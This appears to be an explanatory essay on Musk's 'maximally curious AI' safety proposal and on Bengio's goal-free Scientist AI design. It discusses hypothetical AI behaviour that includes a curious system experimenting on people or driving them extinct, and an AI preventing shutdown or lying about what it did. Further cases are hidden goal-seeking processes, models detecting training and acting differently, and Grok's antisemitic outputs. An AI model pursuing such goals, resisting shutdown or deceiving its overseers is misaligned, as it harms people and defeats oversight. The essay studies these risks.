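Musk adds that such a system has to seek the truth, because nobody with false beliefs understands anything. He thinks engineers could drive an AI insane by making it say things it doesn't believe. He calls all this a matter of probabilities and says trying is better than not trying.

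His argument has since changed. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that the more we expand consciousness, the better "we" can understand reality. By 2026 he expected humans eventually to make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence, and did not expect them to be in control. He told Patel that he is "very pro-human", but that consciousness is what matters. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, in The News, describes a video from about the same time in which he repeated that the most curious AI is the safest.

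In August 2026 Elon Musk told staff at Cursor, a company he had bought, that people won't be able to control AI. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he concluded that his own company, now called SpaceXAI, must be the first to build a technology that does the controlling. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of his reason for wanting to be first. His reason makes some sense if nobody can control such a system but its builder can choose its goal. Much then depends on whether curiosity is a safe goal.

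### More interesting than what?

Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also lose interest in human happiness after studying it. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they knew.

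Musk compares people with rocks and says that Mars is boring next to Earth. But a system that wants to learn as much as possible would compare people with the most informative thing it could put in their place. Suppose it would learn 1 unit a year from a lifeless Earth, 10 from an Earth of free people and 12 from an Earth full of experiments. It would choose the experiments, even though people are ten times as interesting as rocks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, makes this point about alternatives in general.

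When Patel asked why the system wouldn't find robots more interesting than people, Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would add little. Patel answered that the system could make a million different kinds, and Mowshowitz raises the same objection. Musk's reply is stronger if the system already has the rest of the solar system to work with. Earth is then a tiny part of its resources, and humanity is a source of information it can't get anywhere else. The system would therefore have a reason not to destroy people for their atoms, but it could still experiment on them in ways that keep humanity available as a source of information.

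### Does studying people mean leaving them free?

Suppose that lonely people are often ill, and the system thinks it equally likely that loneliness makes people ill or that illness makes them lonely. If both explanations predict the same pattern, the system learns 0 bits about which is right by watching. If it isolates people at random and sees who falls ill, it can learn up to 1 bit. Ethics committees stop human researchers from doing this, but a goal of understanding includes no such restriction.

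Some questions can only be answered by leaving humanity free. Musk's example, "where will humanity go?", is a good one, because a system can't learn how a civilisation develops undisturbed if it interferes. Mowshowitz replies that the question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Whether extinction would count as an answer depends on how the system measures its progress. If it counts how much it learns, as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent does, it would soon have nothing more to learn from an extinct humanity. If it counts how many questions remain open, extinction would settle many at once. Alexander imagines a system of this second kind that empties the solar system to be sure of knowing every fact about it.

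Even a system that wanted to watch free people might not need many. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate most percentages to within about one percentage point, and adding the other eight billion would improve precision little. Large societies may do things that small ones don't, but the system could study one in a reserve. Musk pointed out that humans have created protected zones for chimpanzees. When Patel asked whether this was the best that people could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it to. That instruction is a second goal, and he would hardly need to add it if curiosity already led Grok to care about expansion.

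### Whose understanding?

Musk doesn't specify who should understand the universe. Mowshowitz notices that the goal could be for humans to understand it or for some mind to understand it, and that only the first requires humans. The table applies the steps of the argument to each of three goals.

| Step | Existence goal: somebody knows | Possession goal: the system knows | Priority goal: the system knows first |
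|---|---|---|---|
| The system wants to survive | Only if it would find things that others wouldn't | Yes, while it has more to learn | Yes, while it has more to be first at |
| It wants there to be more minds | Yes, if they add to what somebody knows | Only if they report to it | No, because they are rivals |
| It wants to study people | Only to find out what nobody knows yet | Yes, including what people already know | Only to find out what nobody knows yet |
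| It leaves people free | Only where the question requires it | Only where the question requires it | Less often, because free people might find answers first |

Musk's second step works best with an existence goal. A system with that goal places no special value on its own survival and welcomes any mind that discovers something. But it has little use for human scientists once they are a tiny fraction of all intelligence. With a possession goal, "you have to exist" gives the system a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would also want to learn everything people know that it doesn't, including their secrets. A priority goal makes human scientists competitors, although a system that wanted credit for its discoveries would need to keep someone alive who could give it credit.

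If the goal were for *people* to understand the universe, the system would have to keep some of them alive, whether or not they were interesting, and explain its findings to them. But teaching one person well might be enough to meet the goal, unless it specified how many people should understand and how they should live.

The argument also assumes a single curious system. Suppose two such systems, A and B, share a data centre. With half of it, each learns 60 facts a year, with no overlap between them. With all of it, either would learn 100. If they have existence goals, both prefer to share, since together they learn 120 facts instead of 100. If they have possession goals, then, as with the telescope, each wants the whole data centre unless the other's reports are good enough, which here means they preserve more than two thirds of the findings' value. If they have priority goals, each wants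 the whole data centre however good the reports are.

A and B could also come into conflict over people. An undisturbed population is a rival good, so if A wants to observe an undisturbed city and B wants to experiment on it, only one of them can get what it wants, and nothing about their dispute would protect the people who live there.

### Could anyone train a system to be curious?

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. Rewarding curious behaviour doesn't determine which goal the system learns. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and so prefer that people have no children. It might judge how interesting things are by their complexity, and so prefer random noise to people, like the curious programs that stayed to watch a television.

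The forum essay *Maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that even describing a curious system's goal is as hard as describing good values. Curiosity is a preference for some truths over others. A child may love dinosaurs and be bored by history, and most people care more about gossip than about the electrons in a carbon atom. Somebody would have to choose whose interests the system should have, and Musk hoped to avoid that question by not programming morality.

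Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss Grok in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it care about truth, and that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because free and happy people are an inefficient way to produce truths. In 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. xAI removed posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Fortune (2025). The episode supports only the claim about training, and only weakly, since it involved an instruction to a chatbot.

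Patel pressed Musk on the related problem that a system could understand physics perfectly and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", which is true of a rocket engine but doesn't help people who can't tell what the engine was designed to do. He also wants better tools for finding where a model's thinking went wrong, which could help people detect deception.

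Alexander would rather build a system that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. Musk thinks nobody can control a system far more intelligent than humans, so in his view the owner couldn't make it stop. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who points to a third option, an international ban on building such systems.

### A scientist with no stake in the answer

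Musk infers from "you have to exist" that a curious system would spread intelligence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue from the same premise that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself, and that eliminating people may be the surest way to prevent them from switching it off. They therefore propose a system without goals, which they call Scientist AI.

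The scientist without goals has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Researchers could use the system to speed up their work, check the actions AI agents propose, and help build more intelligent AI safely.

It could also help design experiments. For each possible test of a drug, a researcher could ask the system how probable each result would be under each theory. An ordinary program could then rank the tests by expected information, the quantity that Orseau's agent maximises. The researcher would choose which test to run, and the system would have no goal that favoured one test over another.

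Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the design more formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). A Predictor receives a statement y and a context x, and estimates how probable y is given x and a fixed dataset. Two features are meant to prevent it from having goals.

The first is how the engineers prepare the data, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives along with the facts. The engineers therefore convert most text into records of who said what. "Red is the best colour" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said that red is the best colour", which is a fact about Bengio that the Predictor can explain without sharing his taste. When someone makes a factual claim, the Predictor must also consider that they may have made it because it is true. Users can then ask what is true instead of what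 a person would say.

The second is "consequence-invariant" training. The engineers train the Predictor only to fit the fixed data, and never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after it gave an answer. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as further facts to explain.

Suppose that laboratories A and B each own such a Predictor and want to know the structure of the same protein. Neither Predictor has a goal V to maximise, so neither prefers a world in which it knows the structure, or one in which somebody does. Neither has a reason to want the microscope, hide a result or stay switched on. But the laboratories still have goals, and if their scientists want to be first, they may keep their Predictors' answers secret and bid against each other for computing time.

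### How goals might come back

One worry is that the Predictor might come to want accurate predictions. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors react to the forecast. If it announces a 20 per cent chance of failure, the chance is 20 per cent, but if it announces 99 per cent, depositors panic and the chance becomes 99 per cent. Both forecasts are correct, but the first leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty and the second only 0.08. A system that wanted to predict well would therefore announce 99 per cent, which would probably ruin the bank.

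In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world that the system doesn't affect. The newer design lets the Predictor estimate what each announcement would cause. A separate program then chooses among the consistent forecasts using rules that people can inspect. Training never uses the results of an announcement, so it doesn't reward the Predictor for causing a panic.

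A dangerous Predictor might still arise by accident, for example if training produced a hidden goal-seeking process inside it. Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the data. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

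Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because serious harm would require a Predictor to call many dangerous actions safe, each time in a way that fitted the same plan. If thirty such errors were independent and each had a 50% chance of occurring, all thirty would occur about once in a billion tries. But one hidden process could cause them all. Bengio and colleagues argue that such processes are themselves rare, and that training has no signal that would favour them. Nobody has measured R or C, so the bound is only as convincing as these arguments.

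Goals can return more easily through the way people use the system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask the Predictor what to do next to achieve a goal, do it, report the result and ask again. Together, the person and the Predictor would then be an agent that could have any of the goals in the table, including a priority goal if the person works for a laboratory in a race. Bengio and colleagues rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent misuse.

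The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that an honest question might have a dangerous answer. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. In the 2026 design, the Predictor also estimates the probability that an action, such as releasing an answer, will cause harm, and the system withholds the answer if the added risk is too high. This should catch some dangerous plans, if the Predictor can predict the harm.

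The same post objects that nobody can learn what causes what without acting, so Scientist AI will fall behind systems that explore for themselves. A commenter replied that a system can get a long way by assuming that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The Predictor also doesn't need to act itself, because its data can include experiments people have already run, and people can run new ones it helps design. This may be slower than letting an agent explore, so a company racing its competitors may not choose it.

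### Progress on Scientist AI

Most of the published progress is theoretical. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, announced the formal safety case in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but no finished method. Their results cover a single Predictor and leave open whether several interacting Predictors would also be safe. It is therefore too early to say whether many Scientist AIs would avoid the conflicts between A and B.

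Researchers at LawZero have also tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. All of them could easily detect when the researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Engineers have used one of these, dropout, during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This would matter if it behaved differently then.

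Other researchers give the Predictor a smaller role. In *AI Safety* (2026), an agent might propose installing a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and a separate layer would compare the forecast with safety limits. Independent checks would supplement the Predictor. This doesn't make the agent itself disinterested, so its goals still matter.

### Curiosity that nobody intended

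An agent may come to value knowledge even if its designers never intended it to. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers what an imagined AI researcher called Agent-3 would want. Training would reward it for completing tasks, and learning important things helps with most tasks, so it might develop a "curiosity drive" and seek knowledge even when it has no further use. People may have acquired some of their values this way, by coming to care about things that used to lead to rewards.

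Kokotajlo also gives reasons to doubt that a system would start valuing knowledge. Knowledge is a rather specific thing to value, and many other habits would have earned rewards in training too. The goals the system's developers intended would also have earned rewards, so it might learn those instead.

He and two colleagues estimated the probability that goals of this general kind would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Two of them said 50 per cent and the third said 80, though the forecasters call themselves "extremely uncertain". The category also includes wanting resources, disliking repetition and any other goal that happened to correlate with reward in training, such as making a score counter rise, so the probability for curiosity alone could be much lower.

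If curiosity did arise this way, it would probably be a possession goal. Knowledge helps an agent with a task only if the agent has it, and being told is usually as good as finding out. Agent-3, however, runs as many copies that share a database. For each copy, knowledge in the database is nearly as useful as its own, so it might learn to want the group to have knowledge. The copies would then have little reason to compete with each other for knowledge, but they might still compete with people or with another company's systems. A priority goal seems likely only if training rewarded agents for finding the answer before others did.
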